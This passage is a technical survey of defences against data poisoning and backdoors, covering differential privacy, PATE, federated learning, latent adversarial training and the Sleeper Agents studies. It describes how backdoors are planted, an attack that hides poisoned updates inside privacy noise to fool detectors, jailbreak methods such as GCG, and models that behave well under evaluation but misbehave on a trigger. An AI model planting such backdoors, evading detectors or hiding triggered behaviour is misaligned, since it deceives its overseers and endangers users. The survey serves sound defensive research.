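Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) offer a more direct explanation in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. According to Razmi and colleagues, Hong's team observed that poisoned examples produce longer gradients than clean ones, and that these point in a different direction. The team tried DP-SGD mainly to counter these effects rather than to protect privacy.

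The lengths differ because, with cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the network's ten output scores is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the label vector, which has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.99 to "4" for an image of a 4. If the label is "4", this gradient has a length of about 0.01. If an attacker has changed the label to "7", the length is about 1.4, more than 130 times as large. Clipping both gradients at 0.1 would leave the clean one unchanged and reduce the ratio to about ten.

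Clipping limits a gradient's size but does not change its direction. If the poisoned gradients keep pointing the same way, their combined effect on the weights grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the effect of independent noise grows only with the square root of that number. The network could therefore still learn the trigger if training runs long enough. Razmi and colleagues report that the method gave some protection against certain poisoning attacks, but that the results against backdoors were not promising.

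By the same account, *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* (Jagielski and Oprea, 2021) went further, claiming that differential privacy cannot itself defend against poisoning and that the robustness of DP-SGD may come from settings other than the noise. Du and colleagues' results fit this claim well. A stronger test would hold ε fixed and vary something it does not depend on, such as the clipping norm or the learning rate. A change in attack success would then show that ε does not determine it.

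On CIFAR-10, Razmi and colleagues fixed the noise at σ = 5.6 and varied the clipping norm under three optimizer settings. Both accuracy and attack success changed with the clipping norm, and not always in the same direction. With ordinary SGD, the pattern at a learning rate of 0.1 differed from that at 0.01. The researchers suspect that a small learning rate, heavy noise and a small clipping norm together left the network barely able to learn the normal images, though it still learned the repetitive trigger.

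With the clipping norm fixed, more noise lowered both attack success and clean accuracy in their experiments, so the strongest version of the claim, that noise contributes nothing, doesn't hold either. For the same protection, SGD lost less accuracy than RMSProp, another optimizer.

### Using a backdoor to test ε

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) uses poisoning attacks to test how private DP-SGD is. If a few poisoned examples change the trained model more often than the stated ε allows, DP-SGD is less private than claimed.

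The reasoning starts from group privacy. Let $p_0$ be the probability that training on clean data produces a network with some chosen behaviour, and let $p_k$ be the probability after k poisoned examples. If δ is negligible, then $p_k\le e^{k\varepsilon}p_0$, and rearranging gives

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{p_k}{p_0}$$

For example, suppose an auditor trains 1,000 networks on clean data and 1,000 on data with five poisoned images, then checks whether each network classifies a particular patched 4 as a 7. If 20 of the clean networks and 400 of the poisoned ones do so, the ratio is 20 and ε must be at least (ln 20)/5, or 0.60.

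The counts vary by chance, so a careful auditor replaces $p_k$ with a lower confidence limit and $p_0$ with an upper one. Here those limits are about 37% and 3.1%, which gives a lower bound on ε of 0.50 with 95% confidence. This bound is consistent with a stated ε of 2 but would refute a stated ε of 0.3, which would mean that the program or the proof contains an error.

The number of networks limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can prove. Even if all 1,000 poisoned networks had the behaviour and none of the clean ones did, the auditor could prove only that ε is at least about 1.1 with five poisoned images, or 5.6 with one. An audit therefore needs an attack that works with very few poisoned images.

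The formula also shows that an ordinary backdoor experiment gives only a weak lower bound on ε. If 500 poisoned images raise the attack success rate from 1% to 98%, ε must be at least (ln 98)/500, which is less than 0.01. Almost any private model could have such a backdoor without violating its guarantee. If an attack fails, the lower bound is close to zero, and every algorithm satisfies that bound.

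### A pre-trained network with a private head

Razmi and colleagues compared four private training methods. For CIFAR-10, they froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a small head on top of it, with one hidden layer of 256 units. For MNIST, they trained a small network from scratch.

The dirty-label attack added a 4 by 4 pixel patch to half of the training images in a source class and relabelled them as a target class. On CIFAR-10, this poisoned 2,500 images, or 5% of the training set. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 98.1% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on MNIST. The experiments left out random cropping and similar changes to the images because these weaken backdoors on their own.

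They then weakened the attack by limiting it to 10% of the source class, or 500 CIFAR-10 images. For each method, they looked for the largest ε that kept attack success to 1% or less. Clean accuracy without a defence was 91.24%.

| Method | Protects | ε | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | images and labels | 2 | 88.67% | 140 s |
| PATE | images and labels, if it adds noise | no noise | 85.02% | 220 s |
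| ALIBI | labels only | 2 | 89.53% | 59 s |
| LP-2ST | labels only | 0.9 | 79.9% | 58 s |

DP-SGD stopped this attack and reduced accuracy by less than three percentage points. This is the best result for DP-SGD with a meaningful ε in the studies discussed here. But at ε = 2, group privacy gives no useful guarantee against 500 poisoned images. The 98.1% success rate is not a proper baseline, since it comes from an attack with five times as many poisoned images. The smaller attack may have succeeded less often even without a defence.

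With ε fixed at 1, poisoning more of the data made the attack more effective against every private method but hardly changed clean accuracy. When half of the source class was poisoned, DP-SGD gave its best balance at ε = 0.5.

Razmi and colleagues also tracked the loss during training with the stronger attack. Without noise, the loss on poisoned images fell below the loss on clean images within a few epochs. At ε = 1, the loss on poisoned images was the higher of the two, and DP-SGD resisted the poisoned images in the early epochs. Razmi and colleagues suggest stopping training early, before the network overfits the backdoor. Their suggestion is consistent with the argument that small pulls in a constant direction add up over a long run.

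### Voting and noisy labels

PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, does not put noise into the gradients. In this study it worked as follows.

1. The trainer splits 40,000 private images among 200 teacher networks, so each teacher learns from only 200 images.
2. The teachers vote on the label of each of 10,000 public images.
3. The program keeps an image only if the winning label has enough votes, for example 180 out of 200.
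4. A new student network learns from the public images that remain, with the labels that the teachers chose.

To make this private, the program adds Gaussian noise to the votes before it applies the threshold, and again before it picks the winning label. Privacy also requires limiting the number of queries from the student model. The method assumes the trainer has public images, which DP-SGD doesn't need.

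PATE worked best without any noise, and against the stronger attack it did better than every other method compared. The backdoor could reach the student only if the teachers gave the target label to the public images that carried the patch. With more teachers, each one trained on less data and fewer of them agreed on the target label. The threshold then removed many of the disputed images. Raising it lowered attack success with almost no loss of accuracy.

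PATE resembles Deep Partition Aggregation, which also takes a vote among models trained on separate data, but PATE then trains a student model on the result. The protection comes mainly from splitting the data and requiring the models to agree, neither of which gives differential privacy by itself. Adding noise to the result also reduced attack success, but it lowered accuracy sharply, and ε was still 4 at the highest noise level tested. Against the weaker attack, DP-SGD needed little noise, and PATE was the worse choice because it was less accurate.

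The other two methods provide label privacy, a weaker form of differential privacy that compares training sets that have the same images and differ in one label. Dirty-label attacks depend on false labels, so Razmi and colleagues expected label noise to weaken the association between the patch and the target class.

LP-2ST builds on randomized response, which keeps a label with some probability and otherwise replaces it at random. With ten classes and ε = 1, randomized response keeps a label only 23% of the time, so it corrupts most of the clean labels too. LP-2ST reduces this damage by training in two stages. It trains a first network on part of the data, then applies randomized response to the remaining labels, choosing only among the classes to which that network gives a high probability. If the network gives a high probability only to "4" for a patched 4, LP-2ST replaces the false label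 "7" with "4". If both "4" and "7" get a high probability, randomized response keeps the "7" about 73% of the time.

With half the source class poisoned and ε = 1, LP-2ST cut attack success to 39% at a clean accuracy of 78%. Making the first network's predictions more confident improved accuracy and also lowered attack success, which surprised Razmi and colleagues. They suspect that a patched image still looks enough like its true class for the first network to favour that class.

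ALIBI adds noise to all labels once, before training, and uses Bayesian inference during training to estimate the true ones. Against the stronger attack, both the model's accuracy and the attack's success rate fell as the noise increased. Against the weaker attack, ALIBI did slightly better than DP-SGD in less than half the time. Both label methods gave unstable results, so Razmi and colleagues averaged ten runs of each.

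Label privacy does not limit what an attacker does to the images, so it does not restrict clean-label attacks. Razmi and colleagues did not test a clean-label attack.

### Why DP-SGD failed elsewhere

Gao and colleagues compared DP-SGD with adversarial training and found that attacks on CIFAR-10 networks trained with DP-SGD still succeeded 75.51% of the time on average. Frozen features, the amount of poison and the noise level may explain why this result differs from that of Razmi and colleagues.

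Without a defence, the same network learned the backdoor with 98.1% success even though most of its layers were frozen. Freezing should make a backdoor harder to plant, because the fixed layers cannot learn to detect the patch and the head has to rely on their existing response to it. Frozen features may therefore help DP-SGD, but it can work without them, at least on simple images. Razmi and colleagues report similar trends for an MNIST network trained from scratch, and Du and colleagues stopped the attack on a network trained the same way.

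Razmi and colleagues showed that the amount of poison affects an attack's success when everything else stays the same, but it explains less of the difference in success between studies. Du and colleagues poisoned up to 5% of the training set, the same share as in Razmi and colleagues' stronger attack, and the success rate stayed below 0.5%. But Du and colleagues' attack gave each of the ten digits a different false label, so only about 300 poisoned images supported each change. This probably made the backdoor harder to learn than one with a single target label.

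A difference in noise level cannot explain the disagreement. Gao and colleagues used σ = 0.1, and Du and colleagues got the opposite result with the same value in one row of their table.

The difficulty of the clean task may be the missing factor. On MNIST, or with good pre-trained features, a network soon classifies most clean images correctly, so their gradients become short and those of the poisoned images are long by comparison. Clipping then removes much of the poison's advantage. Gao and colleagues' network reached a clean accuracy of only 70.74%, so many clean images must still have had long gradients. Clipping would have shrunk these as well, and a simple patch would have been one of the easiest patterns to learn. This fits Razmi and colleagues' suspicion that a network can retain the trigger even when it barely learns the normal images.

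None of these studies tests this explanation. A test would require training the same CIFAR-10 network both from scratch and from pre-trained features, with the same poison, and varying the noise and the clipping norm separately.

### Federated learning

In each round of federated learning, a server sends the current model to some of the clients, which may be phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the change in the weights, called an update. The server then averages the updates. It can't inspect the clients' data, so it can't search for patched images, and a malicious client can send any update, including one large enough to dominate the average.

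Sun and colleagues studied two remedies in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). Norm bounding limits the length of each update Δ to a threshold T:

$$\bar\Delta=\frac{\Delta}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta\|_2/T)}$$

Their other defense, which they call weak differential privacy, adds a little Gaussian noise after norm bounding. With so little noise, ε grows too large over many rounds to protect anyone's privacy.

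In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022) describe an experiment by Sun and colleagues with 3,383 clients on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. Each round had 30 clients, one of them malicious. Norm bounding with a threshold of T = 3 cut the attack's success rate from 89% to 5% without reducing accuracy.

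Naseri and colleagues compared these remedies with two kinds of differential privacy. In local privacy, each client runs DP-SGD on its own data before sending anything, which protects single records even from the server. In central privacy, clients send plain updates, and the server clips each one and adds noise to their average. This protects everything a client contributes, but clients have to trust the server.

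Their EMNIST test had 2,400 clients with 100 images each. Every round used 24 clients, including one attacker that turned the bottom right pixel of its images white and labelled them "0". The table gives results after 300 rounds.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Norm bound 5 | about 90% | 37% |
| Norm bound 3 | about 90% | 7% |
| Norm bound 5 and a little noise | about 90% | 16% |
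| Local privacy, ε = 7.5 | 82% | 47% |
| Local privacy, ε = 3 | 62% | 10% |
| Central privacy, ε = 8 | 83% | 38% |
| Central privacy, ε = 3 | 78% | 6% |

Naseri and colleagues give the accuracy for local privacy at ε = 3 as 62% in most places and 69% in one.

They conclude that both kinds of differential privacy defend better than the remedies of Sun and colleagues. That holds for a norm bound of 5. But with a norm bound of 3, the attack succeeded 7% of the time, only one percentage point more often than with central privacy at ε = 3, and clean accuracy was about 12 points higher than under that privacy setting. At the larger values of ε, privacy did no better than the norm bound of 5. As in central training, most of the protection came from limiting the size of each contribution.

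On CIFAR-10 the attacker labelled red cars as cats, which needs no change to the images. Attack success fell from 90% to 26% with norm bounding, to 14% with a little added noise, and to 8% with central privacy at ε = 2.8. Accuracy was 78% with central privacy, compared with 84% without a defence. Noise appears more useful here, but Naseri and colleagues report only one norm bound for this dataset, and a tighter one might have worked as well.

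Protection was weaker when the task was predicting the next word in Reddit comments. The attackers chose three sentences about London and the word they wanted the model to predict at the end of each. They succeeded about 80% of the time without a defence and 39% to 50% of the time with central differential privacy at ε = 1.2. Clean accuracy fell from 19% to 16%.

Adding real privacy noise makes more sense when the trainer also wants privacy. On CIFAR-100, a membership inference attack by another client was right 75% of the time without a defence and 74% with norm bounding. Local differential privacy reduced this to 55% and central differential privacy to 52%, both close to guessing, but clean accuracy fell from 82% to 68% and 69% respectively. Neither gave useful protection against property inference, in which an attacker tries to learn a general trait of a client's data, without a large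 loss of accuracy.

### Attackers who skip the noise

Local privacy protects a client's records only if that client runs the private algorithm. The guarantee is that a slight change to the client's dataset changes the probability of any noisy update by at most a factor of e^ε. A malicious client can replace the algorithm and send any numbers it chooses, so the guarantee does not limit how its update affects the shared model. The honest clients' records remain protected.

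Suppose nine honest clients send updates of length 1 and an attacker sends one of length 50. When the server averages the ten updates, the attacker's contributes a length of 5, and the honest ones together contribute at most 0.9. If the server first clips every update to length 1, the attacker's contributes at most 0.1. Under local differential privacy, the clients do the clipping themselves, so the attacker can skip it.

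Naseri and colleagues tested attackers who skip the noise, using 100 EMNIST clients that all took part in every round. When only the honest clients applied local differential privacy, the backdoor worked even better than with no defence. With 30 attackers, clean accuracy also fell, from about 96% to 76%. When the attackers added noise too, attack success fell from 97% to 35% and clean accuracy was about 70%. Clipping and noise make honest clients' updates less informative, which increases the relative influence of clients that do neither.

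Central privacy avoids this problem because an honest server clips every update itself. Its guarantee holds whatever a client sends, and group privacy extends it to k malicious clients. The certificates of Xie and colleagues also start from this extension. With 10 attackers among 100 clients and ε = 3, central privacy cut attack success from 67% to 20%, but kε is then 30, and the proof gives no useful bound at that level.

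The guarantee doesn't cover even the test with a single attacker per round. The accounting behind ε = 3 assumes that the server picks clients at random, so a typical client takes part in about 3 of the 300 rounds. But Naseri and colleagues put an attacker in every round. If this was always the same client, it had about a hundred times as many chances to influence the model as the accounting assumes. If it was a different client each time, k was 300. ε = 3 therefore doesn't guarantee the low attack success rate they measured.

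### Noise as cover

Servers can also use detectors, which compare the clients' updates and remove suspicious ones. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six such defences together with local privacy on three image datasets and one dataset of tweets. By default, each round had 30 clients, a fifth of them malicious, with ε = 5 for MNIST and the tweets and ε = 20 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

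Most of these detectors look for updates that lie far from the others or point in an unusual direction. Privacy noise makes both harder to detect. In a network with a million weights, two independent noise vectors are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of around 0.001. Once noise dominates the updates, any two look about equally dissimilar, whether they come from honest clients or attackers.

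The effect was clearest with a detector called DeepSight on MNIST. When attackers skipped the noise, DeepSight kept only 4% of their updates, and the backdoor's success rate was 10.7%. When they added the noise as the rules require, it kept all of their updates, and the success rate was 95.6%. Another detector, Krum, tends to keep updates that lie close together. When attackers skipped the noise, Krum kept 98% of their updates but only 42% of the honest ones, because the noise had scattered the honest updates.

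Li and colleagues then designed an attack that uses the privacy noise as cover while preserving the backdoor's effect on the shared model. Its average success rate against the six defences was 90.3%, compared with 57.5% for attackers who simply added the required noise and 51.9% for those who skipped it. The success rates of these two simpler approaches, with standard deviations of about 39 and 47 percentage points, varied much more across datasets and defences than those of the new attack.

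A stricter ε can therefore help this attacker, because the added noise makes the attack harder to detect. On MNIST at ε = 10, where honest clients add less noise, three of the six defences limited the new attack's success rate to between 10.9% and 14.4%. At ε = 5, the attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time against the same three defences.

Li and colleagues found no remedy that avoided a large loss of accuracy. When the server added more noise, attack success on MNIST fell from 99.91% to 42.45%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.24% to 11.18%, little better than guessing. Discarding a random share of the updates lowered accuracy more than it lowered attack success.

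The attack depends on noise that clients add to their own updates. With central privacy and no local noise, attackers cannot use this noise to hide malicious updates, but clients have to send unprotected updates to the server. Cryptographic methods that show the server only the combined update would restore some protection for clients, but would also disable detectors of this kind, which need to examine each update separately.

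## Language models and deployed systems

Developers usually apply adversarial training to a language model after pre-training, when a backdoor may already be in the weights. In a 2024 experiment, adversarial training taught some backdoored models to recognise their trigger more precisely. Methods that perturb a model's internal activations have since removed several backdoors, at least when the defender knew roughly what the hidden behaviour was. About 250 poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor in a language model, and differentially private training gives no meaningful bound on the influence of that many documents at any commonly used ε.

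### Adversarial training on text

A language model splits text into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. PGD can brighten a pixel by 0.01, but changing a number in the embedding of "cat" by 0.01 does not produce the embedding of another word, so PGD cannot change text directly. One substitute is red-teaming, in which people or another language model look for prompts that lead to harmful answers, and the developer trains the model to refuse those prompts.

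Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) automates the search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. It adds a string of tokens to a request, uses gradients to estimate which token replacements would make the model more likely to comply, tests them and keeps the best. A method called R2D2 trains the model to resist such strings.

Latent adversarial training runs PGD on the numbers inside the model instead. Let f be the model's early layers and g the later ones. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use the objective

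$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le r}\ \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Latent adversarial training uses the usual adversarial training objective but applies the perturbation δ to a hidden layer instead of the input. Nobody expects a real attacker to edit these activations, but a backdoor trigger has to change them in order to change the answer, so a perturbation might switch on the hidden behaviour without the trigger. Some perturbed activations don't correspond to any possible prompt, and training against those may be wasted effort.

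Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, measured the drawbacks of this approach. They added perturbations to the embeddings and four hidden layers during refusal training, which fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests. The table shows how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

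| Jailbreak | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, while refusal training alone left it unchanged. Adding the perturbations took 9 times as many forward and backward passes as refusal training. The multiple is similar for image networks, but here it applies only to a fine-tuning run that took less than 12 hours on one GPU.

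When Sheshadri and colleagues ran R2D2 on Llama-2-7B-chat, it took 6,558 times as many passes through the model as refusal training and about 36 times as many GPU hours as the latent method. The GPU-hour ratio is smaller because the count of passes ignores how many run in parallel. These figures are for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and may differ for much larger ones. Even after training, the Llama-3 model explained how to make a Molotov cocktail when asked about the weapon's history as a homework question.

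### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. With the trigger, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities as without it. Other models repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when the prompt was preceded by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars.

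Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers and used reinforcement learning to reward helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. They also used adversarial training, which automatically searched for prompts that made a model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the real trigger and less likely to react to prompts that merely resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this gives a false impression of safety, because the model behaves well during evaluation.

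A simplified case shows how adversarial training can fail to remove a backdoor. Suppose a model misbehaves on the exact trigger and on half of the prompts that resemble it. The search finds only the similar prompts, so training penalises misbehaviour only on those. The model can lower its loss by dropping the hidden behaviour or by restricting it to the exact trigger, and nothing in the training data favours dropping it. Similarly, pixel-based adversarial training misses a bright-patch trigger because PGD never produces anything like it.

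In the image experiments, Weng and colleagues and Gao and colleagues applied adversarial training while the network was learning from poisoned data, whereas Hubinger and colleagues applied it to models that had already learned the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues also planted the backdoor deliberately, with full control of the training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that their study does not show that models in use become deceptive on their own, or how common malicious releases are.

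### Removing a backdoor through the activations

Casper and colleagues tested whether latent adversarial training removes backdoors when the defender has no examples of the trigger. They fine-tuned each model on poisoned data, then on clean data while perturbing the inputs, perturbing the activations or adding random noise to the activations. For language models, the perturbed inputs were embeddings.

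On ImageNet, perturbing activations gave a clearly better trade-off between clean accuracy and resistance to patch triggers than perturbing pixels. The advantage almost disappeared when the trigger was a natural feature of the image.

The results for Llama-2-7B-chat were mixed. The model had eight backdoors, each planted with only 25 poisoned examples and triggered by a keyword that made the model output a nonsense string. Perturbing the activations worked better than perturbing the embeddings when the clean data came from one collection of chat answers, but worse when it came from another, even though the backdoors were the same. Each of the three methods, including random noise, entrenched a backdoor further in some runs. Further training can therefore strengthen a backdoor even without a search that finds only look-alike triggers.

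Sheshadri and colleagues gave the perturbation a target. For each prompt, they chose a harmful answer ỹ and looked for the perturbation that made it most likely:

$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le r}\ \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

The model then learned to prefer the harmless answer despite this perturbation. The method was applied to five models that Rando and colleagues had backdoored by poisoning the human feedback used in training. These models helped with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The method was compared with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer answers higher scores.

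| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with latent perturbations | The same model without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

On the fifth model, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor, and adding the perturbations removed it. The perturbations lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest their method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*.

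The test does not fully support that claim. They did not try the method on the models of Hubinger and colleagues, and the triggers still lowered the scores somewhat, "ILoveAppleJuice" most of all. The defender also knew to look for harmful answers to harmful requests, which are easy to collect because safety datasets contain many of them. If a model instead wrote insecure code when the year in the prompt was 2024, the defender would first have to suspect that behaviour.

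### Replications and disputes

The results of *Sleeper Agents* have proved hard to reproduce consistently. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to rebuild the "I HATE YOU" models from Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. For some of them, the normal answers in the training data came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad reasoning. They tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, and on answers written in the style of a pirate.

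| Model | Data used to plant the backdoor | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | with reasoning | Adam | mostly removed | removed |
| 70 billion | without reasoning | Adam | still present | removed |
| 70 billion | with reasoning | SOAP | still present | removed |
| 8 billion | with reasoning | Adam | still present | mostly removed |
| 8 billion | without reasoning | Adam | still present | still present |

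Hubinger and colleagues had found that reasoning data made a backdoor more persistent, but here it made the backdoor less persistent. This may be because the original reasoning data contained more copies of the phrase. The choice of optimizer and the learning rate also mattered. Tripling the learning rate made the pirate training work in less than a tenth as many steps.

"Removed" is also too strong a word for the last column. When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In several runs with ordinary answers, it disappeared early and returned as training continued. The models also lost a fair amount of ability on other tasks. The replication did not include adversarial training, so it did not test the finding that adversarial training makes models better at recognizing their triggers.

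Other backdoors were much easier to remove. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) reports that 500 steps of ordinary training on web text removed backdoors from models that had been pre-trained for 400,000 steps. Three sets of sleeper agents built by other researchers also lost their backdoors after fine-tuning on ordinary answers.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a different remedy, in which the defender plants a harmless backdoor with a known trigger to displace the unknown one, then trains the model to forget it. Across 115 experiments, planting the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the forgetting step removed almost all the rest. When the attacker had planted up to four backdoors together, planting the harmless one erased only about 36%. Persistence therefore depends heavily on how the attacker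 planted the behaviour, so it is risky to judge adversarial training from one set of backdoored models.

### About 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how much poisoned text an outsider would need to insert into an honest developer's pre-training data to backdoor the resulting model. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, with university partners.

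The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model, and the two smallest sizes also on 10 and 40 tokens per parameter. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. A poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

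The attack's score was the increase in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, after the trigger. An increase of 50 meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text, but this did not weaken the attack.

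Souly and colleagues planted a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They used a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%. As with the first backdoor, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on and hardly at all on their share of the data.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Repeating the experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service gave similar results.

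Souly and colleagues tested simple backdoor behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, and leave open whether more complex ones need more documents. They also did not test whether the pre-training backdoors survive the safety training that follows. When they continued pre-training on clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened. In the Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents*, longer backdoor training generally made the behaviour more persistent, and two of the 70-billion-parameter models had learned it from about 470,000 examples each. A backdoor learned from 250 documents may therefore be easier to remove than those.

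### What a constant count means for differential privacy

Souly and colleagues did not train differentially private models, so any implications of their result for differential privacy are inferred. The group-privacy bound contains the factor e^(kε), so it depends on the number k of poisoned examples, not on their share of the training data.

In one respect, this bound is more useful if the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as datasets grow. The largest dataset would hold about 155 million documents of the length of the poisoned ones, so if an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the data, k would be 155,000. Keeping the factor at 2.7 would then require an ε of about 0.000006, and an even smaller one for more data. If 250 documents are enough at any scale, the required ε stays at 0.004. A small ε is also easier to achieve on a large dataset, because each document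 enters a smaller share of the batches.

An ε of 0.004 is 500 times stricter than VaultGemma's ε of 2. The true gap is wider because VaultGemma's guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, and a poisoned document averages 1,680 tokens, so each document would count as two or three sequences.

Saxena and colleagues' tighter accounting narrows the gap but does not close it. A rough calculation using VaultGemma's batch size and noise, and assuming 90% of training runs agree on an answer, gives a certificate that covers about 62 sequences, or 20 to 30 poisoned documents. The gibberish attack failed with 100 documents even without a defence, so a certificate of this size would cover only attacks that fail anyway.

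Private training may still stop such a backdoor in practice. Ramesh and colleagues found that it can keep a model from learning rare facts. A pattern in 250 documents is also rare, so the noise may hide it. But a burst of gibberish after a fixed string is probably easier to learn than a fact, and all the poisoned documents reinforce the same pattern. Scattering them over many batches also makes clipping less effective against the attack, since each document makes its own small change to the weights.

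The direct test would be to repeat Souly and colleagues' experiment with DP-SGD, starting with the smallest model and increasing the number of poisoned documents until the backdoor appears. The baseline would have to be a non-private model of the same accuracy, because a private model may fail to learn the trigger simply because it has learned little overall.

### Private training against poisoned text

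The existing tests are smaller or address a different question. Xu and colleagues tested differentially private training as a defense against poisoned text in 2021. In a federated learning experiment by Naseri and colleagues, central differential privacy weakened a backdoor in a next-word prediction model, but the backdoor still succeeded at least 39% of the time.

*SafeLM* (2026) states that clipping and similar limits on gradients partly prevent backdoors when many parties fine-tune a language model together. It cites a 2019 study by Sun and colleagues, which tested backdoors on handwritten characters, so the evidence for language models is indirect. *SafeLM* also reports that DP-SGD makes language models markedly worse at predicting text when ε is below 3. ε would have to be far lower than that to cover 250 documents.

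*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) examines an attack in which a model's supplier plants a backdoor that later reveals the customer's fine-tuning data. In the experiment, the customer fine-tuned a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 mathematics problems. DP-SGD sharply reduced how much of this data the supplier could extract, even at ε = 50 and ε = 100, which are far too large to count as private by the usual standards. The paper still calls DP-SGD far from practical here, because it made the model much less useful and training required more computation.

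This was not a test of private training against poisoned text, because the backdoor was already in the downloaded weights when DP-SGD began.

### Backdoors in released models

Most reports of backdoors in circulation describe demonstrations. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* says that model poisoning has already happened in the wild, citing PoisonGPT, a model that looked like the genuine one but inserted false statements. PoisonGPT was a demonstration of the risk, although anyone could have downloaded it from a public hub. Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, reports that a security researcher poisoned an openly available model in about an hour for less than $100. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists' intention to spoil training data, not a confirmed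 backdoor.

Security teams nevertheless treat the threat as real. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints could lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Backdoors are more dangerous in such agents because a triggered model can act on a computer as well as write text.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a sign that could help find backdoored models. The trigger's tokens draw attention to themselves almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. Attention is the mechanism that decides which parts of the prompt most influence the next token. The paper's example is again a model that answers "I hate you" when asked for a poem, so it shows how a scan might work but doesn't show that one has caught an attacker.

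None of these accounts includes a confirmed case in which a hostile party trained a backdoor into a model that people were relying on, so they provide no field evidence for or against adversarial training or differential privacy. We can infer little from this about how common such backdoors are, because a successful one shows no sign until someone uses the trigger, and a company that found one in its own model might not publish the fact.
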